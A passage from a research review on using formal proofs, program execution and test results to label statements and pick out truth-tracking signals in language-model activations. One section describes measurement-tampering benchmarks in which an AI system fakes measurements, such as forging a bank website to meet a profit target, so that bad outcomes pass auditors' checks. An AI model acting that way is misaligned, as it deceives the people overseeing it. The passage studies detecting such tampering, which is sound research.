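| They never leave this remainder on division by 8 | True | False |
| They sometimes leave this remainder on division by 8 | False | True |

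A signal that reacts only to the number, or only to "never", gets two of the four statements right. Difficulty doesn't predict the label either, since both statements about 7 need a real proof and both about 3 need only a small example. The kernel needs to accept only two proofs to label all four statements, because each proof shows that one statement is true and its opposite is false.

Familiarity is harder to balance. Only the original theorem is likely to appear in a textbook, so a signal that tracked familiarity would label it true and the others false, and would be right three times out of four. Sun and colleagues took their problems from printed magazines and textbooks to reduce the chance that models had seen them online. Using newly invented theorems would reduce that chance further.

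### Step labels from Lean

Lean can also supply labels for the individual steps of a proof written in ordinary language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train a verifier, a model that judges whether proof steps are correct. They gave about 17,800 theorem statements to language models, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to write each step both as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and as the line of Lean that carries it out. The model had one try and got no feedback from Lean, because it would have used feedback to repair the mistakes that the team wanted to collect.

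Lean checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got "incorrect". A second model read Lean's error message, tried once to fix any purely syntactic error, and sorted the remaining failures by cause.

In one attempt, the task was to show that, for any given bound, some larger number divides the sum of certain powers of its own divisors. The model proposed the number 1, and Lean rejected the step claiming that 1 was above the bound, since that isn't true for every bound. The next step stated that 1 divides the sum for 1. This is true, but the step was also labeled "incorrect" because it came after the failure. The labels therefore show whether the proof is sound so far rather than whether each step is true, so researchers couldn't use them directly to choose a truth feature.

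Over a third of the failed attempts broke down in the formal writing rather than the mathematics. The share is 35.8% in the paper's text, but the rows of its table add up to 34.8%. Neither figure includes the slips that the second model repaired, which the paper doesn't count separately. In one formal failure, a step used a true fact about divisibility but named the library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each class of formal failure without seeing the labels, it judged 77% to 93% of them sound, depending on the class. The team removed all the attempts with formal failures, which left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps in total.

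Even after this, many of the "incorrect" labels are doubtful. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound, but it disputed only one of 52 proofs that Lean had accepted. Opus 5 can be wrong too, but the difference suggests that a Lean failure is much weaker evidence than a Lean acceptance.

The team also had to remove clues to whether a proof was correct. In an earlier version of the data, 55.2% of the incorrect proofs contained phrases that pointed out their errors, such as "does not follow". The source of a problem was another clue, since one collection, NuminaMath, supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs but only 21% of the correct ones. Labeling every NuminaMath proof incorrect and every other proof correct would be right about 85% of the time. To counter this in training, the team repeated the rarer kind of proof within each source.

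### What the LeanPRM verifier learned

The main verifier was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. It read a theorem and the proof steps in ordinary language, but not the Lean lines, then labelled each step and gave an overall verdict. The step labels counted for 70% of its reward and the verdict for 30%. On a proof with an error, the step score was the share of correct steps it recognized multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it caught. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof were wrong and the verifier caught only step 6 but gave the right verdict, its reward was 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. Multiplying the shares prevents the verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label, unless the first step is wrong.

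Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the verifier on LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 theorems kept out of training, half with a correct proof and half with an incorrect one. A proof counts as a success only if the verifier labels every step correctly. They compared it with the untrained model and with two models that had the same amount of training on other material, one on PRM800K, a large collection of human-written step labels, and the other on solving problems, with a reward for the right final answer. The table also gives results on four benchmarks from other teams, each with its own scoring method.

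| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted only | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |

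Lean labels beat human labels on every benchmark except ProcessBench, which counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The team thinks this difference in criteria explains most of the gap but hasn't tested this. The results on the outside benchmarks are better evidence than those on LeanPRM-Bench, which came from the same process as the training data.

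The practical gain was small in one test. Given 16 attempted proofs of an olympiad problem, the verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

So labels from a formal checker can improve a model's judgement of ordinary prose, at least within mathematics. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from Lean, because the team didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Some of the gain may come from practice on long proofs. The training also rewards predicting Lean's verdict, which is what a checker-running simulator does. We therefore can't infer from the scores what Qwen3-4B believed about these proofs before training.

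### Votes propose and a proof decides

*JURY-RL*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), is closer to the idea of finding candidates without labels and using a checker to choose among them. It trains a model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and this answer into Lean, a second checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to write a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

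The comparison method, voting alone, rewards the most common answer without checking it. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and the others in coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Voting alone | JURY-RL | Trained with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
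| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Models trained with proofs scored one to three points higher than those trained with voting, and about the same as those trained on known answers. The gains were uneven. On MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, the largest model scored 50.0% with JURY-RL and 43.8% with voting, but on a coding test it scored 14.7% with JURY-RL and 18.4% with voting.

When Lean finds no proof of the most common answer, JURY-RL neither rewards that answer nor treats it as false. Giving all eight solutions zero would teach the model nothing, because the training method compares their rewards with one another. So among the less common answers, JURY-RL favours those with more support. Suppose four solutions give the unproved answer, three give a second and one gives a third. With the settings used in the experiments, each solution in the largest group gets −0.0025, each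 in the second group gets about 0.086, and the last gets about −0.25. The eight rewards add up to zero.

Across the three models, this rule averaged 37.1, giving zero to every solution averaged 35.8, and rewarding the most common answer even when Lean found no proof averaged 31.0. Chen and colleagues take the last result as a sign that rewarding unproved answers does damage. But according to the paper's own formulas, rewarding the most common answer with or without a proof is the same as voting alone, which averaged 35.0. Training runs with what should be the same reward therefore ended four points apart on average. JURY-RL's average lead over voting is only two points, so it could partly be luck.

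The experiment also supports leaving unproved statements unlabelled. The system confirmed about 30% of the correct answers with one proof attempt and nearly 90% with 16. Researchers who labelled every failure "false" after one attempt would have mislabelled about 70% of the correct answers. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were correct, and most of the mistakes came from the translation into Lean.

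A checker can choose only among the candidates it receives, and the same limit applies to truth features. At the worst point measured in one training run, the most common answer was wrong and a less common one was right for about 9% of the problems. But in roughly four out of five cases where the most common answer was wrong, none of the eight solutions was right. Also checking the second and third most common answers changed accuracy by almost nothing.

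JURY-RL's task is also easier than choosing a truth feature. JURY-RL can try to check the answer to every training problem before rewarding it, while a truth feature chosen on theorems must also work where no checker is available.

### A small experiment on activations

*LeanPRM* and *JURY-RL* both train models on the models' own written output. Neither uses Lean's verdicts to choose among signals in the activations, but a small experiment could do so with an open-weight model and existing tools.

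1. Researchers assemble groups of four matched statements like those about 2ⁿ + 1, keep only the groups that Lean can label completely, and have a person compare each English sentence with its Lean version.
2. They put an opinion from a fictional character, such as the Alice of the DeepMind experiments, in front of each statement. Alice is right half the time. This encourages the model to represent a human view that the researchers can recognize.
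3. They train a probe with labels on a separate batch of theorems. If it does no better than guessing on new ones, the model probably doesn't know enough about them, and the researchers need easier theorems.
4. They run a label-free search such as CCS and save eight probes. With both readings of each probe, this makes 16 candidates.
5. They score the candidates against Lean's labels and keep the best one.
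6. They test that candidate on everyday facts, again with Alice's opinion in front, using answers that played no part in the choice.

The four statements in a group are closely related, so each group should count as one observation. If the right candidate leads every rival by 20 percentage points, the earlier formula gives a 1% chance of choosing wrongly with about 370 groups. The most expensive models that Klingner and colleagues tested cost up to about 7.5 cents per proof attempt, so 32 attempts at one hard theorem in each group would cost less than $900.

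The researchers should also choose a candidate using the same number of everyday facts in place of theorems. If both sets of labels lead to the same candidate, the theorems have added nothing for this model. If the candidate chosen with theorems follows the truth on new facts while the one chosen with everyday facts follows Alice, proof-checked labels have helped where ordinary labels did not. If the candidate chosen with theorems follows Alice once the subject changes, there would be little reason to trust that choice on questions whose answers we don't know, because it has already failed where we could check.

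## Experiments with program execution and test results

Labels for programs are easier to produce than labels for theorems, because a computer only has to run the program. But "this program works" can mean that it gives a certain output on a certain input, that it passes a certain set of tests, or that it always does what it is supposed to do. Running the program establishes whether the first two are true, but tests the third only on the inputs used.

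### Outputs, test suites and specifications

The narrowest labels are for claims about a single run, such as "given the list [5, 8, 7, 1], this function returns 12". A computer runs the function and compares its output with 12. This works for any program that halts within the time allowed, as long as its output doesn't depend on random numbers, the clock or a network. If a program runs out of time, researchers know only that it didn't finish, but they can still get a label by asking whether it halts within a million steps. They count steps instead of seconds so that the answer is the same on every computer.

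A test suite is a list of inputs with their expected outputs. Running a program on each input and comparing the outputs also determines whether it passes the suite.

A specification describes what a program should do on every permitted input. One wrong output proves that the program doesn't meet its specification, but correct outputs prove that it does only if the tests cover every permitted input. A computer can try all 65,536 possible inputs to a function of two whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. A function that is wrong on 1% of its inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. To label a function "correct" when they can't test every input, researchers need a proof, and therefore a formal specification that someone has translated faithfully from ordinary language.

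A test suite can also leave out a whole requirement, such as security. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a model's code will work and another to predict whether it will both work and be secure.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

One task discussed by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The reference solution counts positions from zero, as Python does, so it looks at the first, third and fifth numbers. A language model's failed attempt works like this:

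```
def odd_sum(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

The loop starts at position 1, so the function looks at the second and fourth numbers instead. If the test suite contains only two tests, that [3, 3, 3, 3] gives 6 and that [2, 4, 6] gives 0, the function passes both. But on [5, 8, 7, 1] it returns 1, although the right answer is 5 + 7 = 12. A reviewer who counts positions from one would think the function is correct and the reference solution is wrong.

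The last row of the table uses an example from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). A function that should return x + y returns 2x, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

| Program and tests | Correct | Passes these tests | Looks right to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, two tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong positions, two tests | No | Yes | Yes |
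| Wrong positions, with [5, 8, 7, 1] added | No | No | Yes |
| 2x instead of x + y | No | Yes | No |

A model might have an internal signal for each of the last three columns. If researchers take their labels from the two-test suite, they mark the wrong-positions function "true", which counts against the signal for correctness and in favour of the other two. If they add the third test, the label becomes "false" and now counts in favour of the signal for correctness and against the other two.

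The signal for "passes these tests" is a small version of the checker-running simulator, since it matches the verdict of someone who runs the tests and believes the result. With the groundwater plan, researchers had no label that could expose such a signal, but here they need only one more test. A signal for "passes the larger suite" would not be exposed by that test, just as a reporter can switch to simulating a better overseer. Ruling out all signals of this kind requires a proof or a test of every input, which only some programs allow.

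### Picking the right program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues looked for a correctness signal in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each task's reference solution with a failed attempt, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and subtracted one set from the other. They found the direction along which these differences varied most. A new program scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

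For each test task, the probe had to pick the reference solution out of four programs, the other three of which had failed the tests. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the better of two ways of asking the model how confident it was. HumanEval contains short, interview-style problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that call outside libraries.

| Model | BigCodeBench, stated confidence | BigCodeBench, probe | HumanEval, stated confidence | HumanEval, probe |
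|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 51.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 7.0% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24.7% | 50.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 27.3% | 56.3% | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The probe won every time, but the right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and language models wrote all the wrong ones. A probe that only detected whether a language model wrote a program could therefore pick the right one every time. The models' own probabilities suggest that model-written programs differ markedly from the reference solutions. On BigCodeBench, the program to which a model gave the highest probability was the right one only about 5% of the time, far less often than by guessing.

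A second test avoids this problem, because a language model wrote all the programs to be ranked. On HumanEval, taking the program with the highest score improved the success rate by an average of 21.3% over a single try, compared with 17.7% for a system trained to rank programs. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, but picking a program at random already gave a gain of 32.5%.

### Does the signal carry over to other programs?

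In a larger follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method. Subtracting the average activation of the wrong programs from that of the right ones generally worked better than the original method. The best approach on BigCodeBench averaged the activations over the whole program and picked the right program 71% to 77% of the time. On HumanEval, it was better to use only the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

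The next table shows how accuracy depended on the programs used to find the direction. Each figure is an average over the four models, the prompts and the reading positions.

| Programs used to find the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Failed attempts at beginners' tasks (MBPP+) | 35.2% | 44.4% |
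| Tasks invented by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark, one planted fault per program | 19.6% | 47.6% |

A direction found on easy tasks lost much of its accuracy on BigCodeBench, and one found on invented tasks did no better than guessing. Small samples may explain part of this. The 2025 study used only five invented tasks to find the direction, and the follow-up largely reuses its set-up. These losses occurred even though all the benchmarks use the same programming language, Python.

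For the last row, the team made each wrong program by changing one detail of a reference solution, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept it only if it failed the tests. The resulting direction picked out the unaltered BigCodeBench program 83.3% of the time on new examples of this kind. On independently written attempts, its accuracy was 19.6%, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's ordinary programs raised this to 32.9%, so part of the drop came from reading the wrong layer.

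This would be expected if the original probe relied partly on authorship, because a damaged copy has the same author as the original program. But the team also had a language model rewrite the damaged programs and added these versions to the data. Accuracy on independent attempts stayed at 19.0%, which is hard to explain by authorship alone. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognizing a damaged copy and judging an independent attempt are different properties. So a signal selected using one kind of checked program may fail on another kind, even though the question is still whether the code is correct.

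### Judging the program or the problem

Probes can score much higher when they compare programs written for different problems. For his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Klassert had four newer open-weight models write programs and used test suites to label them. He kept all the programs for a given problem together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on a problem it had trained on. The table gives AUROC for small classifiers built from decision trees. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained algorithmic problems.

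| Model | LiveCodeBench, last token of the code | LiveCodeBench, first token of the answer | BigCodeBench, last token of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

On LiveCodeBench, most of the signal was already present at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the program. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read the activations even earlier, at the end of the prompt. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt would be correct. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the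 probe still reached 0.842.

Because the program doesn't exist yet, these probes can't be detecting whether it is correct. They may be detecting that a problem is easy, or of a type the model usually solves, as similar probes might on mathematics. That is useful for deciding when to trust a model, but a researcher choosing a truth feature needs a signal that distinguishes a right program from a wrong one for the same problem. The four-way choice that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used requires such a signal, since all four programs attempt the same task.

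Klassert also tried to locate the faulty lines in programs known to be wrong. He had another model repair each program until it passed its tests, then marked the changed lines as faulty. In the best case, the probe's three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time. Random guessing may do fairly well here too. In Qwen3-Coder's wrong programs, 42% of the lines counted as faulty, so three random picks would include one about 80% of the time if faults were spread evenly. For GPT-OSS-20B, 17% of the lines counted as faulty, so random picks would succeed about 43% of the time.

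A probe that identifies wrong programs may not show what the model believes about them. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that an outside probe may recover an answer from the model's activations even when the model's remaining layers cannot decode it.

### When every test passes and the outcome is bad

In 2023, Roger and colleagues had already built four datasets in which a bad outcome can pass the checks. They were studying measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. One dataset turns the vault story into short Python programs. A "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that initially contains a diamond, and three measurements then report the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed form contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a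 hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports shine and prints the contents. All three measurements then wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. Detectors can use the measurements from both parts but get no true labels for the untrusted part. The score is the AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones. All the measurements are positive for both kinds of success, so a detector that only predicts measurements has no direct way to tell the two kinds apart.

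The function-correctness dataset applies this design to ordinary code, with five to ten test results as the measurements. The trusted part consists of functions of at most four lines, excluding wrong ones that passed even one test. The untrusted part consists of longer functions, 5% of which pass every test but are wrong. A detector therefore has to learn from short functions whether to predict "correct" or "passes these tests" on long ones.

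The simplest detector was trained only on the trusted examples. Others also used the untrusted measurements. One looked for signs of failed tampering, on the theory that inconsistent measurements, such as high hardness but no shine, often mean that somebody tried to fake the result. Another removed the direction in the activations that best separated examples with all measurements positive from the rest, then trained a probe on what was left.

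On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple ones. The paper's results section reports that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but its summary table reports that all four did. On function correctness, no method beat the simple ones. The model used there, CodeGen with 2 billion parameters, was poor at predicting both the test results and whether the functions were correct, so it may have had little knowledge for a detector to find.

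A third dataset shows more clearly that a probe trained on trusted labels can fail. In its stories, an AI system has to reach a profit target and auditors check the accounts. In some, the system plans to forge the bank's website instead of earning the money. A probe trained on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the others, so it tended to rate forged profits as more real than genuine ones. This dataset uses GPT-4's judgments as the truth, so it is weaker evidence than the diamond programs, where running the code shows what is in the list.

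Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data, so they tested no detector against an AI system trained to evade it. They also showed the model the tests, a setup they considered very unrealistic. The later code probes use stronger models but don't distinguish passing the tests from being correct. Klassert's and Ribeiro's teams both count a program as wrong only if it fails the benchmark's tests, although audits have found faults in public coding benchmarks. Their experiments therefore would not penalize a probe that only detects whether a program passes these tests. Researchers could penalize such a probe by scoring it on programs that pass a small test suite but fail a larger one.

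## Probes that predict whether a model's own solution is correct

A probe can often predict whether a model's own answer to a mathematics or logic question will be right, but much of this success may come from recognizing hard questions. The same may be true of some of the code probes, which worked before the model had written any program. A difficulty signal is little help in finding a truth feature, because an answer to a hard question can as easily be true as false.

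### A true statement and a right answer

Whether a statement is true and whether a model's own answer is correct are different properties. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) uses logic puzzles such as this one: it is not raining, and if the valve is not closed, it is raining. It follows that the valve is closed.

| Statement | Model's answer | Is the statement true? | Is the answer right? |
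|---|---|---|---|
| "The valve is closed" | True | Yes | Yes |
| "The valve is closed" | False | Yes | No |
| "The valve is not closed" | True | No | No |
| "The valve is not closed" | False | No | Yes |

The last two columns match when the model answers "true" and are opposite when it answers "false". If the model gives each answer half the time, a signal that perfectly tracks whether its answers are right predicts whether the statements are true no better than chance.

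Labels for the model's own answers take very little work to produce. A program generates puzzles, the model answers each one several times, and the checker marks the answers. Four answers to each of 1,000 puzzles give up to 4,000 labels, and the model's mistakes provide the examples of wrong answers. The labels are insufficient only if the model makes too few mistakes. One of Kirin's tests on school mathematics had to be repeated with more problems because it produced only 21 wrong answers to score.

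### Stopping once an answer is right

Reasoning models often reach a right answer and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize when the model could have stopped. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained one intermediate answer. A language model compared these answers with the known solution, and the probe used the activations at the end of each piece to predict whether that piece's answer was correct.

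They tested six open-weight models on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (harder competition problems), and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). The table gives AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
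| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

For this model, probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but did poorly on logic puzzles, even when trained on them. Transfer was less consistent in other models. For example, a probe trained on MATH with QwQ-32B scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

The best AIME probe was 91% accurate, but it was tested on only 104 answers to 25 problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's AIME probe was 85% accurate, but its other reported scores imply that only about 12% of the answers were right. Calling every answer wrong would therefore have been more accurate, at about 88%.

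Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probes were calibrated, so that answers rated 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. On the kind of problem a probe was trained on, the average gap between rating and accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.14. The gap rose to 0.28 when they tested the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH probe on AIME.

The probe can save computation if the reasoning is cut off at the first answer it rates above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

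Probes could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. Their accuracy on MATH peaked at 79% and was about 10 points lower halfway through a piece. Calling every answer correct would be at least as accurate as the probes were at halfway, so the halfway figure is weak evidence by itself.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't make full use of this information. However, a signal for problem difficulty could explain part of the result, because easy problems are also the ones where stopping early is safe.

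### How far difficulty can go

A probe that detects only how hard a question is can get a high AUROC. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Then three quarters of its right answers are to easy questions, and seven eighths of its wrong answers are to hard ones. A probe that gives every answer to an easy question the same high score, and every answer to a hard question the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

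Probes that use only a model's activations from before it answers show that this can happen in practice. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. A linear probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model's answer would be right, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. The probe also worked on other sets of factual questions.

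Long reasoning weakens such predictions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict whether the majority vote over five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, would be correct. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. But on a related task, predicting the model's rate of success, the network lost more accuracy than the linear probe, so some information may have become harder to extract with any probe.

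*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity during reasoning helps predict correctness once the problem's difficulty is known. In an analysis planned in advance, summaries of that activity gave no detectable improvement on new problems. A later search over windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens found none either. The paper also closely reconstructed an earlier positive result, but the reconstruction predicted correctness no better than chance when comparing answers to the same problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did.

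### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Earlier versions of the paper used activations from just before the final-answer line, but 56% of the answers had already stated the right conclusion by then. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that state a conclusion within them. Using the same number of tokens from every answer also prevents the probe from relying on length.

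On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. Token confidence, which measures the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, scored only 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the comparison method six facts about each one, including how many steps its proof needs.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all answers | Right answer scored higher, same question |
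|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Adding the activations raised AUROC over all answers by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the true gain may be zero. The activations clearly helped in comparisons between two answers to the same puzzle, although this result is based on 73 pairs from 43 puzzles.

That signal may reflect how early an answer states its conclusion more than a judgement of whether the answer is correct. In 78% of a larger set of pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the information was also in the text. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on school mathematics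 and in 57% on a sister model, and either result could be due to chance.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher AUROC, 0.95, for a linear probe that reads finished solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, so its ratings barely reflected the errors that the probe found. Probes on four other models had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems.

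Yuan and colleagues also had models solve each of 50 problems five times and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, error scores were on average 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong solutions. If the scores follow bell curves, a wrong solution would score higher than a right one in about 65% of pairs, which suggests that much of the 0.95 came from differences between problems. The same conversion gives 67% and 69% for two other models, but 54% for Qwen2.5-14B. For a reasoning model, right solutions had higher error scores on average than wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both.

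### Attempts to repair the answers

Yuan and colleagues argue that the signal reflects how well the reasoning is going but does not influence it. They tried four ways of using it to raise accuracy.

- **Steering:** they subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most three points for the 3-billion-parameter model and four for the 7-billion one. The strongest setting cost the smaller model six points.
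- **Choosing among attempts:** they kept whichever of 12 solutions had the lowest error score. This gave 62% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger, while taking the most common answer gave 75% for both.
- **Self-correction:** they asked the model to revise its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only those known to be wrong raised it by one.
- **Patching:** they replaced activations from a wrong solution with those from a right one, or blended the two. An equal blend lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

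These results show that the probe is a poor tool for repair, but they don't establish that the error signal has no influence. Patching activations into a different piece of reasoning can disrupt everything else the model is doing, so a collapse after patching doesn't show what the error signal itself does. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't test causation. Subtracting the error direction did help in the paper's patching table, raising the larger model's score from 33% to 47%, but all of that model's scores in the table are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain is two more problems solved.

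Kirin also failed to improve answers by steering, despite testing seven ways of choosing the direction. But the probe was useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. Accepting the 70% of answers it rated highest gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when answers were rated by length and token confidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes that a belief must play a part in what the model does, and none of these signals has yet met that requirement.

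### Mistakes that look like successes

A self-correctness probe can do well on average and still miss the errors that ruin a solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models' wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. For some solutions, it almost never succeeded, even from the beginning. For others it could recover from every point, and for a third group it could recover only up to one particular step.

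For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step as more likely right than wrong. It made the same mistake with about the same share of solutions that were out of reach from the start, and with 47% of those that were still recoverable. This may be because the model reasons consistently from an error such as a wrong sign, so nothing later in the solution indicates a mistake.

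Overall, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back to check its work. The team also trained a probe to find the ruinous step in the smaller model's solutions. In ten training runs, it never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. The team labeled that step using few restarts, so errors in the labels may partly explain the failure.

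A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the success rates after each restart. It gave lower scores to solutions ruined by one step than to recoverable ones, the opposite order from the first probe. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the model's sense that it is right may not be a single feature.

### Reading the right answer and the given one

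In arithmetic, researchers can probe separately for the correct answer and the model's answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum (7 for 327 + 471). The best probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate on data in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Most error detectors, whether built from such probes or trained directly on right and wrong answers, were also over 90% accurate.

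The two numbers were readable in an early layer, but their sum became readable only in late ones. This is evidence that the probes don't just read the numbers and do the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to turn into the right output.

The detectors kept about 85% accuracy when the team applied them unchanged to addition steps in the model's solutions to word problems. They flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When the team asked the model to redo these steps, it corrected up to 21 of the wrong ones (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged. The experiments mainly cover addition by one small model, and the team trained the detectors only on the first digit.

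Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, made a similar separation for whether a problem has a solution at all. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing facts or adding contradictions. One unsolvable version was to count the licence plates that begin with two different letters, given that the two letters must be the same, and a Llama model answered 1,170.

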